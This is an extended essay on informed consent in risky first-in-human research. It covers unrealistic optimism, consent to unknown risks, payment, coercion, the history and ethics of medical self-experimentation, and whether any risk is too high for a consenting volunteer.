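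Most of the patients surveyed thought they were more likely than other participants in their trial to have their cancer controlled, gain some health benefit and avoid harm from the drugs, as The ASCO Post reported in *Unrealistic optimism poses ethical challenges may affect informed consent process*. Most members of a group can't have better prospects than its typical member, so many of these patients must have been too hopeful, although the survey can't show which ones. Patients who understood the trial's purpose were about as prone to this optimism as those who didn't, so a better explanation of the purpose would probably not have corrected it.

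Ethicists disagree about whether such optimism invalidates consent. According to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (2024), some think it undermines autonomy because it can lead patients to make treatment decisions and life plans they would otherwise have rejected. Others see no harm unless it leads to choices that clearly conflict with the patient's values and goals. The size of the error and the person's circumstances also matter. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips, a mistake that might matter much less to someone else.

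A researcher could ask volunteers whether they would still join if they knew they would do no better than the average participant. If they would, optimism isn't the reason for their choice. But people may not be able to answer this accurately. In interviews for *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics* (2026), one participant insisted before the trial that they had no strong expectations, but afterwards recognised that they had hoped for more than they admitted.

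Volunteers can also reasonably hope that a trial will help them. Phase 1 cancer trials traditionally offered participants little benefit, but *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* (2022) notes that current ones may have more potential to help. A blanket warning to expect no benefit may therefore be wrong too, so researchers need to tell volunteers what recent trials of similar treatments achieved.

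### Agreeing to what nobody can describe

These mistakes all concern facts that somebody knows. But when the first person receives a new device, nobody knows how likely the harms are, and there may be some that nobody has thought of.

One view is that people can consent to uncertainty itself. Someone who consents to an operation permits an act, such as placing electrodes on their brain, but doesn't have to approve every result. Bromwich and Millum's honest researcher relies on this, because her volunteer agrees to take the drug knowing that it may have undiscovered risks. Medical researchers are normally in her position. If honest ignorance made consent invalid, nobody could validly consent to be the first to take a drug, and later patients couldn't benefit from what the first volunteers' experience showed.

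One objection to consent under these conditions is that a warning about "unknown risks" gives volunteers nothing to weigh. They can compare a 3% risk of stroke with other risks they have taken, but they can't tell whether they would have accepted an unforeseen harm had they known about it. The difficulty is greater for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which radically change what people know or who they are, including what they value. Volunteers would have to judge the result by values that it might replace. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* raises the same problem for drugs that alter perception, and notes that a number of scholars consider disclosure without understanding insufficient for informed consent.

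The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views on when consent is valid despite poor understanding. Some philosophers think it is valid if the researchers gave the volunteer a fair opportunity to understand. Others require volunteers to know how poor their understanding is and choose to go ahead anyway. The second view suits first use better, because an opportunity to understand means little when nothing more is known. Volunteers can recognize that some outcomes are unimaginable and still decide whether the purpose is worth the risk.

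This defence has a weakness that Bromwich and Millum partly acknowledge. In their account, a researcher who doesn't know about a risk can't be hiding it, so if she is ignorant because she failed to read the journals, she has neglected a professional duty but hasn't invalidated the consent. A company could therefore run fewer animal tests to avoid finding risks it would have to disclose. Its volunteers would know that the risks were unknown, but might assume that someone had tried to find out. So consent to uncertainty depends on somebody checking that the developer is honestly ignorant of the risks and has done the affordable tests. In a trial, the FDA and the ethics committee can check this.

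### A consent statement for the first person to receive a device

Consent forms often deal with ignorance in one sentence, saying that there may be risks that are currently unknown. A better form would separate the risks that doctors have measured, those they have reason to suspect and the matters on which they have no evidence. Suppose a company has developed a sheet of electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain, and wants to place it in a paralysed person for the first time. With invented figures, the core of the statement might read:

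> We are asking your permission to open your skull and lay a thin sheet of electrodes on your brain. You would be the first person to have this device. We want to find out whether it is safe, and we do not expect it to treat your paralysis. If you say no, your usual care will not change. Surgeons have opened the skull in this way for decades, and we know the operation can cause bleeding, infection, seizures or a stroke, any of which can disable or kill you. Of the last 200 people who had a similar operation here, six had a serious complication and one of them died. We also suspect that the device itself carries risks. We placed it in 12 sheep for up to a year, and in two of them scar tissue grew under the sheet and weakened the signal. This could happen to you, but we cannot tell you how likely it is. The battery has never overheated in our laboratory, but if it did so in your head, it could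 burn your brain. Nobody knows what the device does after a year, because no animal has had it for longer. Nor do we know whether it causes headaches or changes mood, because sheep cannot tell us. It may also harm you in a way that nobody has thought of. If you could not accept a serious harm that we failed to predict, you should say no. We will tell you about any new risk as soon as we learn of it, and ask you again whether you want to continue.

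The consent form's opening paragraph covers what Millum and Bromwich think a volunteer must understand. For known risks, the form gives a count of real patients. For suspected risks, the company explains why it suspects them and admits that it has no probability estimate. The paragraph on unknown risks states where the evidence ends, so a volunteer who cares most about changes of mood can see that nobody has studied them.

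The company should also not assume that a problem is rare because none of the sheep had it. If a complication affects 22% of recipients, the chance that none of 12 recipients will have it is 0.78^12, or about 5%. Early feasibility studies in people have the same limitation. A harm that affects 18% of recipients has about a one in 20 chance of affecting none of the first 15 participants, so even the sixteenth volunteer accepts considerable uncertainty about the risks.

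A signature on this statement would not show that the volunteer understood it. Tam and colleagues found that participants did worse on several points when interviewers asked open-ended questions, probably because multiple-choice questions let people guess. So the surgeon could ask the volunteer to explain in his own words what might go wrong, what he expects to happen and why he wants to take part. If he answers that the device will probably get him walking again, he should not have the operation yet.

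### Desperation

Patients who join trials often have few alternatives. In interviews for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023), one patient said they would "go through hell and high water" to be rid of the disease, and others hoped for a magic bullet. One felt lucky to be getting the drug free because it cost about £3,000 per treatment.

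One criticism is that desperation distorts volunteers' thinking, so that they don't properly consider the risks. This can happen, but a researcher can check whether it is true of a particular volunteer. Pugh and colleagues doubt that it is true in general, because people with few appealing options can still choose autonomously among them. A woman with ALS may have thought about her options more carefully than most healthy people think about theirs.

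A lack of decent alternatives doesn't by itself make consent invalid, though the other complaint is that it leaves people no real choice, however clearly they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky study. If his lack of alternatives made his consent involuntary, a rich patient whose only hope was a drug with terrible side effects couldn't validly consent to it either, and her doctor would have to let her die, which can't be right. Some reply that the poor man's case is different because injustice caused it. But after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, surgeons could rightly amputate limbs to save consenting patients, whether or not negligent builders had caused their injuries.

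A useful test for coercion is whether the person making the offer has narrowed the volunteer's options. A robber who says "your money or your life" has narrowed them, while a researcher who offers a new treatment to a dying patient has added one. Most researchers pass this test, but they may still be able to make the choice freer, for example by giving the patient the treatment whether or not he joins the study. A company testing an implant could likewise offer volunteers ordinary assistive equipment, such as an eye-tracking computer, before asking them to consider surgery.

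### Payment and undue inducement

Ethics committees often worry that money will tempt people into studies they should avoid, but the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argues that they should almost never worry about this. Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* explains that he defines an undue inducement as a highly attractive offer that impairs someone's judgement and so leads them to accept serious risks to their fundamental interests. An ethics committee should already have rejected any study with such a bad balance of risks and benefits. If it has, payment can't lead anyone to take those risks, even if it impairs their judgement. If it hasn't, the committee should change or stop the study, since cutting the payment would leave the danger in place.

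Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch write in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* that people elsewhere consider it normal to pay for goods and services, and call it theft when someone takes them without paying. It is odd, then, to treat paying research participants as a necessary evil.

Emanuel's argument is strong for a study of a well-understood drug. But it relies on the committee's estimate of the risk, and in a first-in-human trial the committee is guessing too. A volunteer's own caution is then one of the few remaining safeguards, and a large payment could weaken it. A committee also judges risks for participants in general, so it could approve a trial that is reasonable for most people but a terrible choice for the violinist, who might ignore the risk to their fingers if the fee were high enough. Neither point justifies a ban on payment. Researchers could pay for time and inconvenience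 at an ordinary rate and ask about each volunteer's work and plans before enrolling them.

Emanuel's argument depends on a committee having approved the risk, so it offers no reassurance outside research. For example, a company could pay people to give an untested AI agent access to their bank accounts without anyone reviewing the plan first.

### Fear of being left behind

Healthy people can also feel pressure to accept an experimental technology. Kane (2026) argues in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that Silicon Valley's insistence that AI will soon be everywhere has pushed people to adopt it out of fear of being left behind, with little idea of where it will take them. She also doubts that refusing is always a real option, since someone who gives up smartphones to protect their data may lose touch with their community.

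Under the usual philosophical definition, coercion is a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they agree. A company that predicts that people without AI agents will fall behind isn't threatening anyone. If the prediction is true, it gives people a reason to adopt the technology, just as a terminal illness gives a patient a reason to try a new drug. If the company exaggerates, the problem is misleading disclosure, because people then choose based on false information.

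An employer has power over the people it asks to volunteer. Suppose a manager suggests that staff connect an experimental agent to their work accounts, and an employee fears a bad review if she refuses. She is in a similar position to a patient whose doctor runs the study. If she agrees because of that fear, and the fear is well founded, she hasn't freely consented, even if the manager never mentions a penalty. If the manager orders her to use the agent, she isn't a volunteer at all. An employer who wants volunteers has to let people refuse without harming their careers and convince them that they can, perhaps by having someone other than their manager collect the answers.

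## Self-experimentation

Consent is least in doubt when the researcher and the volunteer are the same person. Millum and Bromwich hold that researchers must disclose risks so that they don't control someone else's decision by controlling the information. This concern doesn't arise when a scientist works alone and injects herself with her own preparation. If other people may still object to what she does, their reasons probably have to concern something other than her consent.

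### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The judges also set out ten principles for research on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The fifth forbids any experiment that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

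The American health lawyer George Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, thinks the judges should have left the exception out. He traces the exception to a worry about the US Army's own record. In Cuba in 1900 and 1901, an Army team under Walter Reed let mosquitoes that had fed on yellow fever patients bite volunteers, including members of the team. The prosecutors expected the Nazi doctors to argue that Americans, too, had knowingly risked their subjects' lives. Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy, the two main doctors working for the prosecution, each proposed wording for Article 5 that mentioned the yellow fever experiments. The experiments came up during Ivy's testimony, but he said he couldn't recall the details, and they made little difference to the trial.

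Reed was never a subject in his yellow fever experiments, but his colleague Jesse Lazear was, and died. The nurse Clara Maass also died after letting infected mosquitoes bite her in 1901. According to *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024), the public reaction to her death helped end the yellow fever experiments on people.

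Annas concludes that a researcher's willingness to be a subject does nothing to justify research that threatens lives. He would have called Reed's studies unethical because they would predictably kill people who weren't investigators. His argument is convincing wherever other people take part, because a researcher accepts a risk of death only for himself.

Annas doesn't ask for ethics review when a scientist is her own only subject. He says this isn't research at all and calls it "self indulgence". But he also describes research as testing a hypothesis to gain generalisable knowledge, and some people have done that by experimenting on themselves.

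### What one person's experiment can establish

In 1984 the Australian physician Barry Marshall swallowed a culture of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, because other doctors doubted it had anything to do with peptic ulcers. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and treated it with antibiotics. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2005, and Pugh and colleagues write that his work has probably saved millions of lives.

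In 1929, Werner Forssmann threaded a tube from a vein in his arm into his heart and documented it with an X-ray. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* recounts that his employer dismissed him. He later shared a Nobel Prize.

A single case was useful in both experiments because each man set out to show that something could happen. One man's illness showed that the bacterium could cause gastritis in a healthy person, and the other's survival showed that a tube in the heart need not be fatal.

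A single self-experiment is weak evidence that something is safe. In 1892, three scientists swallowed cholera bacteria. Elie Metchnikoff had no symptoms, Max von Pettenkofer had a mild illness, and Rudolf Emmerich became severely ill. In 1904, three Americans took an oral typhoid vaccine that accidentally contained live bacteria. Two of them caught typhoid and the third stayed well. If only the luckiest member of either group had taken part, the result would have been falsely reassuring.

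Such results have influenced policy. Brabin and Brabin describe how the French physician Antoine Clot put pus from a plague patient into cuts in his own skin in 1835, stayed well, and became a prominent opponent of the theory that plague is contagious. England and Australia abolished their plague quarantines in 1841, although Anthony White had died eight days after rubbing a plague patient's discharge into his skin in Egypt in 1802.

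### How dangerous it has been

Allen Weisse's *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research* (2012), the best-known count, reports 465 documented self-experiments from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Eight scientists died as a direct result of theirs, a rate of about one death for every 58 experiments.

This figure averages over very different activities, from breathing an anaesthetic to catching a fatal disease, so it isn't the risk that any particular self-experimenter runs. Brabin and Brabin counted only experiments with infectious material, nearly all by doctors, and found 182 between 1767 and 2022. They describe 11 deaths, including one researcher who probably infected himself on purpose. That is a death rate of about 6%, more than three times Weisse's.

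Both counts also depend on what people wrote down. Brabin and Brabin point out that no registry of deaths existed and that many self-experiments may have gone unreported. Unrecorded deaths would make the true rate higher, unrecorded uneventful experiments would make it lower, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Modern cases may be even harder to count because researchers now experiment on themselves largely in secret, according to the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. Heroic stories may also distort the counts, and *Self-Experiment Rebooted* (2026) finds that they distort the ethical debate as well.

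Deciding what to count is hard even with good records. James Carroll, another member of Reed's team, recovered from severe yellow fever and died years later of heart damage that the disease may have caused. The Sicilian Salvatore Calandruccio infected himself with nearly every human parasite on the island and survived, so the death rate depends on whether he is counted once or a dozen times. The rate also leaves out people who survived with lasting injuries.

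### Is there anyone to protect?

Hanley, Bains and Church, in *Review of Scientific Self-Experimentation* (2019), examined medical ethics from Hippocrates to modern trial rules and found no ethical barrier to self-experimentation. They argue that when the investigator really is the subject, there is no other party to protect. They think institutions shouldn't stop self-experimenters or bar them from using facilities unless the circumstances are exceptional.

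In a survey of members of the US National Academy of Sciences, the Royal Society and the European Academy of Sciences, half of those who replied had experimented on themselves, and about a fifth had done so in a serious way. Most thought the practice valuable, but more rated injections of biological products, radiation exposure and surgical implants negatively than positively. Scientists who had experimented on themselves may have been more likely to reply, so the true proportions could be lower.

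Davis (2003), in *Self-Experimentation*, would discourage the practice except in certain cases of unusual risk. One reason is that an experiment without proper controls or enough subjects seldom produces meaningful results. Another is that scientists now work in teams, and junior members may feel they have to take part.

The second reason matters more for consent, because it means many so-called self-experiments involve someone with power over the subject. When Patrick Manson wanted to show that mosquitoes carry malaria, infected mosquitoes shipped from Italy to London bit his son, a medical student, who developed the disease. The son may have been eager to help, but he was in a poor position to refuse. In 2022 a Chinese psychiatrist tested a COVID vaccine on himself before proposing to study it in his patients, and 15 psychiatrists on his team took it too. Pugh and colleagues accept that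 the case for a formal consent process is stronger when the experimenter belongs to a team. Hanley, Bains and Church's argument therefore covers only people who act alone.

Even self-experimenters can misjudge the risk. Pugh and colleagues reply that self-experimenters have often been experts, and that Marshall understood what the bacterium would do better than the doctors who doubted him. Marshall was right, but only the experiment could show it. People who test a disputed theory on themselves usually estimate the danger by assuming the theory is right. Pettenkofer drank a cholera culture to show that the bacterium alone couldn't cause serious disease, and his life's work in public health depended on the answer. Otto Obermeier, who discovered the microbe that causes relapsing fever, died after injecting himself with a cholera vaccine he had prepared. Some critics worry that the prospect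 of scientific glory stops people from weighing the risks properly. Pugh and colleagues are sceptical of this, as they are of the worry about desperate patients. But they think committees should help check that self-experimenters understand the risks, and a colleague with no stake in the theory could do much the same.

### Performing an experiment and publishing it

Pugh and colleagues distinguish performing an experiment on oneself from publishing it. They think the ethics of performing a self-experiment depends on the kind of activity it is. If it is plainly research, with a planned method meant to produce generalisable results, they see no reason to exempt it from the usual ethics review. If it is treatment in a hospital, the ordinary rules of medical care apply. If it is neither and endangers nobody else, they think other people should not interfere.

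Because published results can affect patients and public trust in science, they want editors to ask whether the experimenter understood the risks and chose freely, whether the risks were reasonable, and whether the experiment or its publication could seriously harm others. An experiment can meet these criteria without prior ethics approval. They still encourage self-experimenters who expect to publish to seek approval, provided the review is quick enough not to deprive them of the treatment's benefit.

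*An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer* (Forčić, Mršić and colleagues, 2024) describes how Beata Halassy, who co-wrote it, treated her own cancer. The cancer had already returned once after a mastectomy and chemotherapy when, in 2020, doctors found a tumour that had grown into the chest muscle. Halassy told her oncologists that she would inject it with viruses before trying anything else. They agreed to monitor her so that they could stop the injections and use conventional treatment if something went wrong.

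Over three weeks she gave herself seven injections of a measles vaccine strain. She followed these with three injections of vesicular stomatitis virus, an animal virus that usually causes flu-like symptoms in people at worst. The tumour first swelled from 2.47 to 4.28 cubic centimetres, then shrank to 0.91. It no longer invaded the skin or muscle, and surgeons removed it two months after the first injection. The worst side effect was a fever with shivering, which took three days to clear. After surgery she took trastuzumab, a standard drug for one type of breast cancer, for a year. She was still free of cancer 45 months after the operation.

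Pugh and colleagues think that publishing Halassy's self-experiment was justified. Halassy was an expert in growing viruses, though not in using them against cancer, and she had a life-threatening disease. She chose viruses with good safety records, which also limited the risk of infecting people around her.

One detail in the case report weakens their argument. Halassy chose the viruses partly because she expected the tumour to be triple-negative, a type with few effective treatments. Doctors took a biopsy, but she started the injections without waiting for the result, which showed that the tumour had become HER2-positive. Trastuzumab targets that type, so she had a better conventional option than she thought. Her consent was probably still valid, since she knew the result was pending, but an independent reviewer might have asked her to wait a few days for it.

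The viruses are the most likely explanation for the shrinkage, because she had no other cancer treatment in those two months. Her long remission also followed surgery and a year of trastuzumab, an effective drug, so it is hard to say how much the viruses contributed to it.

Halassy had trouble finding a journal because of ethical concerns about self-experimentation, including that other patients might copy her and put off treatments that work. Forčić and colleagues warn against using viruses as a first treatment for cancer and call for formal trials. They also stress that the treatment was possible only because the patient was a virologist. Pugh and colleagues add that any report of a small-scale experimental treatment could tempt patients to try it, whoever the subject was.

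Editors may have to decide whether to publish a valuable result from an experiment that fails the test. Pugh and colleagues imagine someone who runs a very dangerous experiment during a psychotic episode and happens to discover something important. Under a strict view, the editor could not publish the result, while an editor who looks only at consequences might feel obliged to. They leave the disagreement open.

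### A vaccine recipe and a gene-editing injection

In 2020 the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC) set out to make a COVID vaccine that its members could spray into their own noses. *Self-experimentation with vaccines*, by Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, reports that the group put the design, materials and instructions online so that anyone could buy what they needed and make the vaccine. Preston Estep, one of the group's founders, worked in a private laboratory that he had bought with another founder, Don Wang. He estimated for a BINJ reporter (2020) that the vial he was holding contained about 400 doses.

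Halassy treated herself and knew her own medical history thoroughly, whereas RaDVaC wrote a vaccine recipe for strangers, including people with no training in immunology. Everyone who followed the recipe was formally a self-experimenter, but those without training depended on information from others, as trial participants do. RaDVaC's *SARS-CoV-2 Peptide Vaccine, Gen 10* (2021) opens with terms under which readers confirm that they are consenting adults and take full responsibility for making and using the vaccine. Agreeing to those terms may settle who is to blame if something goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether the reader has understood the document.

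The main worry was that people who wrongly believed they were immune could take more risks and infect others. One user, in *Another RadVac Testing Update*, estimated a roughly 90% probability that the vaccine had worked, based on test results and the group's own paper. That user had thought about how the tests could mislead, but many others might not. A home user also had no control group, so avoiding COVID for a few months would prove little.

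Critics also feared that the project would damage public confidence in vaccines. The law professor Jacob Sherkow called the potential harms "substantial" in The Harvard Crimson's *The Fringes of the Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). Estep took leave from a Harvard-affiliated genetics project, partly because of the outrage. RaDVaC replied to its critics in the journal Science with a letter titled *Transparency is key to ethical vaccine research* (2020). Openness lets experts find mistakes in a recipe, but it also spreads the recipe to people who can't find them. Neither side's argument settles whether the project damaged trust, which is an empirical question. George Church, who with two co-authors found no ethical barrier to self-experimentation, was Estep's mentor and former doctoral adviser, so that defence didn't come from a neutral party.

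In 2017 Jo Zayner, a biohacker (an amateur who experiments with biology outside institutions), injected herself with a home-made gene therapy based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, hoping to grow more muscle. She had no disease to treat, so the possible benefit was much smaller than Halassy's. The FDA responded by warning the public about do-it-yourself gene therapy.

Under Pugh and colleagues' approach, Zayner was probably entitled to inject herself, since the physical risk was hers, but a journal would have much less reason to publish the result than it had in Halassy's case. Pugh and colleagues do worry about the consequences of such stunts, because the same tools can do great harm through malice or misunderstanding, and an accident could turn the public against properly regulated gene therapy.

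### What universities allow

Weisse wrote to ethics committees and learned that some might refuse to approve any self-experiment. When Hanley, Bains and Church surveyed committees, about a third of those that replied had a policy on self-experimentation and about a third didn't require review. Committees with a policy were as likely to require review as those without one. According to Brabin and Brabin, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics, would require people who act as their own subjects to get a committee's approval.

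Under US law, a careless project can attract less scrutiny than a careful one, because federal rules define research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge. Scientific American points out that this definition excludes a badly designed experiment that is unlikely to yield useful data and aims only to protect a small group. The main federal rules also cover federally funded research, and RaDVaC took no federal money. But Guerrini, Sherkow and colleagues (2020) call it a legal and factual error to believe that self-experiments never need ethics review or never fall under FDA rules.

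Annas would require review when several investigators experiment on themselves together, even if the risk seems trivial. He cites three Danish doctors who tested whether alcohol can enter the body through the feet. They reasonably thought the experiment was safe. But a small change, such as putting the alcohol in their eyes, would have made it dangerous, and a committee could confirm that nobody planned such a change.

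Refusing self-experiments outright can make matters worse, because researchers may go ahead without oversight. Marshall swallowed his bacteria without telling his institution. Harvard's review board didn't want self-experiments in university laboratories, so RaDVaC worked in Estep's private one, without an independent ethics board. In *The Regulation of Neuro-Hacking*, Lennon, Rigney and Molnár propose that self-experimenters defer to their institutions, which would in return support them and accept liability. This would give a university a reason to examine each plan properly, though cautious lawyers might also refuse more of them.

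Pugh and colleagues propose questions for journal editors and suggest that committees ask the same ones about each self-experiment. They think it is a mistake to refuse every self-experiment or to treat them all as outside a committee's remit.

### What a self-experiment tells other volunteers

*Going first* explains that until the late twentieth century, researchers often regarded testing a treatment on themselves first as the ethical thing to do, because otherwise they would be exposing someone else to an untested treatment. The British nutrition scientist Elsie Widdowson said in 1958 that investigators shouldn't do to others what they weren't prepared to do to themselves. Lawrence Altman, a physician who wrote a history of the practice, told the Daily Herald that a researcher's willingness to take the risk first should reassure the people who receive the treatment later.

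When Waldemar Haffkine gave himself three times the recommended dose of his plague vaccine in front of students in Bombay, he showed that he believed in it. People who suspect that a researcher is hiding a danger have good reason to take such a demonstration seriously, but a sincere researcher can still be wrong.

In the 1930s John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie, working on separate American teams, developed polio vaccines and injected themselves without serious harm. Both vaccines later gave some children polio. Charles Nicolle, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on typhus, exposed himself to infected lice and to serum from recovered patients, and stayed well. When he repeated the procedure on children, they became infected. Adult researchers may already be immune to a disease that can paralyse a child, and children can't give the consent that made the researchers' own risk acceptable.

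Davis argues that a self-experiment isn't enough to show that it's acceptable for other people to take part, because the investigator may be more willing to take risks than they are and may not be medically typical. A self-experiment also isn't necessary, since ethics review and informed consent are better ways to decide. A researcher who is too old, too healthy or pregnant may be an unsuitable subject even if the trial is sound.

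Article 5 made its exception for physicians, but a person's authority over their own life can't come from their profession. If Halassy was entitled to take her risk because she understood it and chose it freely, a patient or an engineer who understands a risk equally well has the same right. A researcher who recruits that person is in a different position, because she acts on someone else's body, usually knows more than he does, and gains from his agreement. She has to explain the danger and check that he has understood it, even if she has already taken the same risk herself, and a committee may still refuse to let her offer it to him.

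## Whether any risk is too high to accept

A committee that refuses a study as too dangerous overrules competent adults who understood the danger and agreed to it. The refusal is easy to defend when the study is badly designed, because the volunteers would be risking their lives for nothing. It is much harder to defend when the study is sound and the only objection is that a volunteer might die.

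US federal rules set no risk ceiling for consenting adults. *Limits to research risks* (Miller and Joffe) explains that researchers must avoid unnecessary risks, and that the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code is stricter, but it doesn't specify how likely death must be for an experiment to be wrong. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) reports that most review committees nevertheless treat some risks as too high, whatever the volunteer wants.

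There is no agreed limit on the risk a volunteer may accept. According to *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, proposed limits include a 1% risk of death and the risk taken by living organ donors. A US kidney donor's risk of dying soon after the operation is now around 0.01%, so the two limits can differ a hundredfold.

The dispute is mostly about net risk, the part of the risk that the volunteer's own possible medical benefit doesn't offset. A cancer patient in a drug trial may face a high risk of death but no net risk if the drug is also their best chance of living longer.

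### Consent and a good enough reason

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021) that there is no absolute limit on the risk volunteers may accept. If they give informed consent, the social value of the research only has to outweigh the risk. Chappell thinks public policy should promote the overall good and respect people's choices about their own lives, and a valuable study with willing volunteers seems to do both.

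Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, expresses this weighing as a ratio. A committee would divide the total expected harm to participants by the expected benefit to everyone else, and the study would pass if the result was less than one. Stopping a study that passes would frustrate the volunteers and leave other people worse off. But Steel assumes a separate limit on the risk to each participant, and an example from Segal and Wendler shows why someone might want one.

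Segal and Wendler imagine a study of ten adults, each with a 50% risk of death, that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving treatment for a common illness. On average, five volunteers would die. If success would prevent more than 50,000 deaths, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and Chappell's view would permit the study as long as all ten gave informed consent. Segal and Wendler think it would be clearly unethical. Someone who shares Chappell's view could doubt that ten people would agree to this with a clear mind. That is a reason to examine their consent very carefully, but the disagreement remains if all ten understand perfectly well.

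Steuwer (2024), in *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing*, argues that expected value calculations can justify risks that are too high. Suppose researchers say that removing a living patient's lung would almost certainly kill the patient but has a tiny chance of ending a pandemic. Ending a pandemic would do so much good that the expected value could favour the operation. Steuwer regards this reasoning as fanaticism and thinks a high risk to one person is excessive when the chance of helping anyone is small.

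### Why researchers might have to refuse

Miller and Joffe worry about public trust. They point to the deaths of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene-transfer trial and Ellen Roche in an asthma experiment, and to a UK drug trial that made several healthy volunteers severely ill. All three cases provoked strong public reactions, and people who stop trusting researchers may stop supporting or joining their studies.

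Segal and Wendler object that if a deadly study were wrong only because it damages public trust, it would become acceptable once researchers kept it secret or ran it while a war distracted the public. Their objection shows that trust can't be the whole explanation, but protecting trust remains a practical reason for caution, which is all that Miller and Joffe claim.

Another argument appeals to researchers' integrity. If researchers owed participants the loyalty that doctors owe patients, they could never expose them to a serious net risk. But that loyalty would also rule out much ordinary research, since even taking blood from a healthy volunteer doesn't help the volunteer. Miller and Joffe reply that research isn't a profession devoted to participants' best interests.

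Steuwer's version is more convincing. A climber who wants to go up El Capitan, a cliff in California, without ropes only needs other people to leave them alone. But a researcher asks people to take a risk that wouldn't exist without the trial, for a purpose other than their own good. Steuwer compares this to a burning skyscraper that somebody might save by running into the basement, though doing so would almost certainly kill them. Even if it would be wrong to hold that person back, it doesn't follow that others may give them the means to do it.

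Segal and Wendler think the limit on acceptable risk comes from the limits of consent. Consent permits someone else to do what would otherwise wrong the person consenting, but they think it cannot permit some acts. For example, a person's consent cannot make it acceptable for someone else to play Russian roulette with a gun to that person's head. They argue that people make mistakes, and that being able to authorise such acts would hurt them far more often than it helped. They add that respecting people includes caring about their survival as well as their choices.

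The surveys of trial participants support the premise about mistakes, since more than a third of those surveyed mistook research for treatment. But a limit that exists because people in general make mistakes will also stop the unusual volunteer who has made none. Segal and Wendler accept this because research rules have to suit most participants, who could usually find a safer way to help others. A committed libertarian will see the limit as hard paternalism, which is an accurate description of how it treats that volunteer.

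### Savulescu's test for reasonable risk

Miller and Joffe ask committees to judge each study individually rather than fix a limit on risk in advance, and to be cautious because the benefit of any single study is uncertain. To show why this uncertainty matters, they imagine healthy people who give up a kidney for a laboratory experiment on transplantation, after which the researchers discard the organ. The donors run the same risk as people who give a kidney to a patient, yet most ethics committees would hesitate to approve the experiment. Miller and Joffe think the main reason is that a transplant will very probably help a particular patient, whereas an experiment may help nobody.

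In an emergency, the benefits of research can be larger and arrive sooner. Miller and Joffe suggest that the risks of Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments might be acceptable today in a comparable crisis. They also warn that overly protective committees can fail patients by forbidding research that would have produced treatments.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu developed a framework for making these judgements, which Pugh and colleagues adapt to self-experiments. It asks:

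1. Is there a known risk before the experiment starts, and how large is it on the evidence available at the time?
2. Is the risk as small as possible, or could the researchers reduce it?
3. Could more research give a better estimate of the risk to this participant, without costing them the chance to benefit?
4. Are the possible benefits, to the participant's health and to science, worth the risk?

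The framework sets no numerical limit on risk, so a 1% risk of death might be reasonable in one study and a much smaller risk unreasonable in another. The second and third questions are important because they help identify risks that nobody needs to take, however willing the volunteer. Even Beata Halassy's careful treatment of her own cancer leaves some doubt about the second question. Pugh and colleagues note that she injected viruses made to research standards rather than clinical ones, and that her case report doesn't explain why.

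People who agree on the facts may still disagree on the fourth question. One committee member could value the knowledge more than another does, and the framework includes no way to settle the disagreement.

### Infecting healthy people on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, recent trials of this kind had no reported deaths and lasting harm was extremely rare, although some complications may have gone unpublished.

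In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed testing COVID vaccines by deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus. In an ordinary Phase 3 vaccine trial, thousands of people receive a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait for some of them to catch the disease. Under the proposal, researchers would first find a suitable dose of the virus, then give about 100 volunteers a vaccine or placebo, expose all of them to the virus and compare the results. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people would join a short safety study without deliberate infection. Eyal and colleagues thought this could save months, when every week of delay would mean many thousands of deaths.

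Eyal and colleagues planned to limit the risk by recruiting only healthy people aged 20 to 45, monitoring them closely and guaranteeing them the best available care. The vaccine might protect some volunteers, and doctors might have better treatments by the time of the trial. They also wanted volunteers from places where the virus was spreading fast, since those people would probably catch it anyway. Taking part could then add little to their overall risk, or even reduce it. The argument that volunteers would probably be infected anyway is sound for a bus driver in a badly affected city, but weaker for someone who could work from home until a vaccine arrived.

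Tens of thousands of people signed up with 1Day Sooner, a group founded in 2020 to represent people willing to join such trials. Steel cites a survey of prospective volunteers in which 95.9% put helping others and possibly saving lives among their top three reasons, while 4.1% listed payment and 8.2% listed guaranteed access to critical care. This is evidence that the volunteers weren't mainly after money. The survey doesn't show whether they had a realistic idea of how much good the trials would do, and Steel accepts that some may not have.

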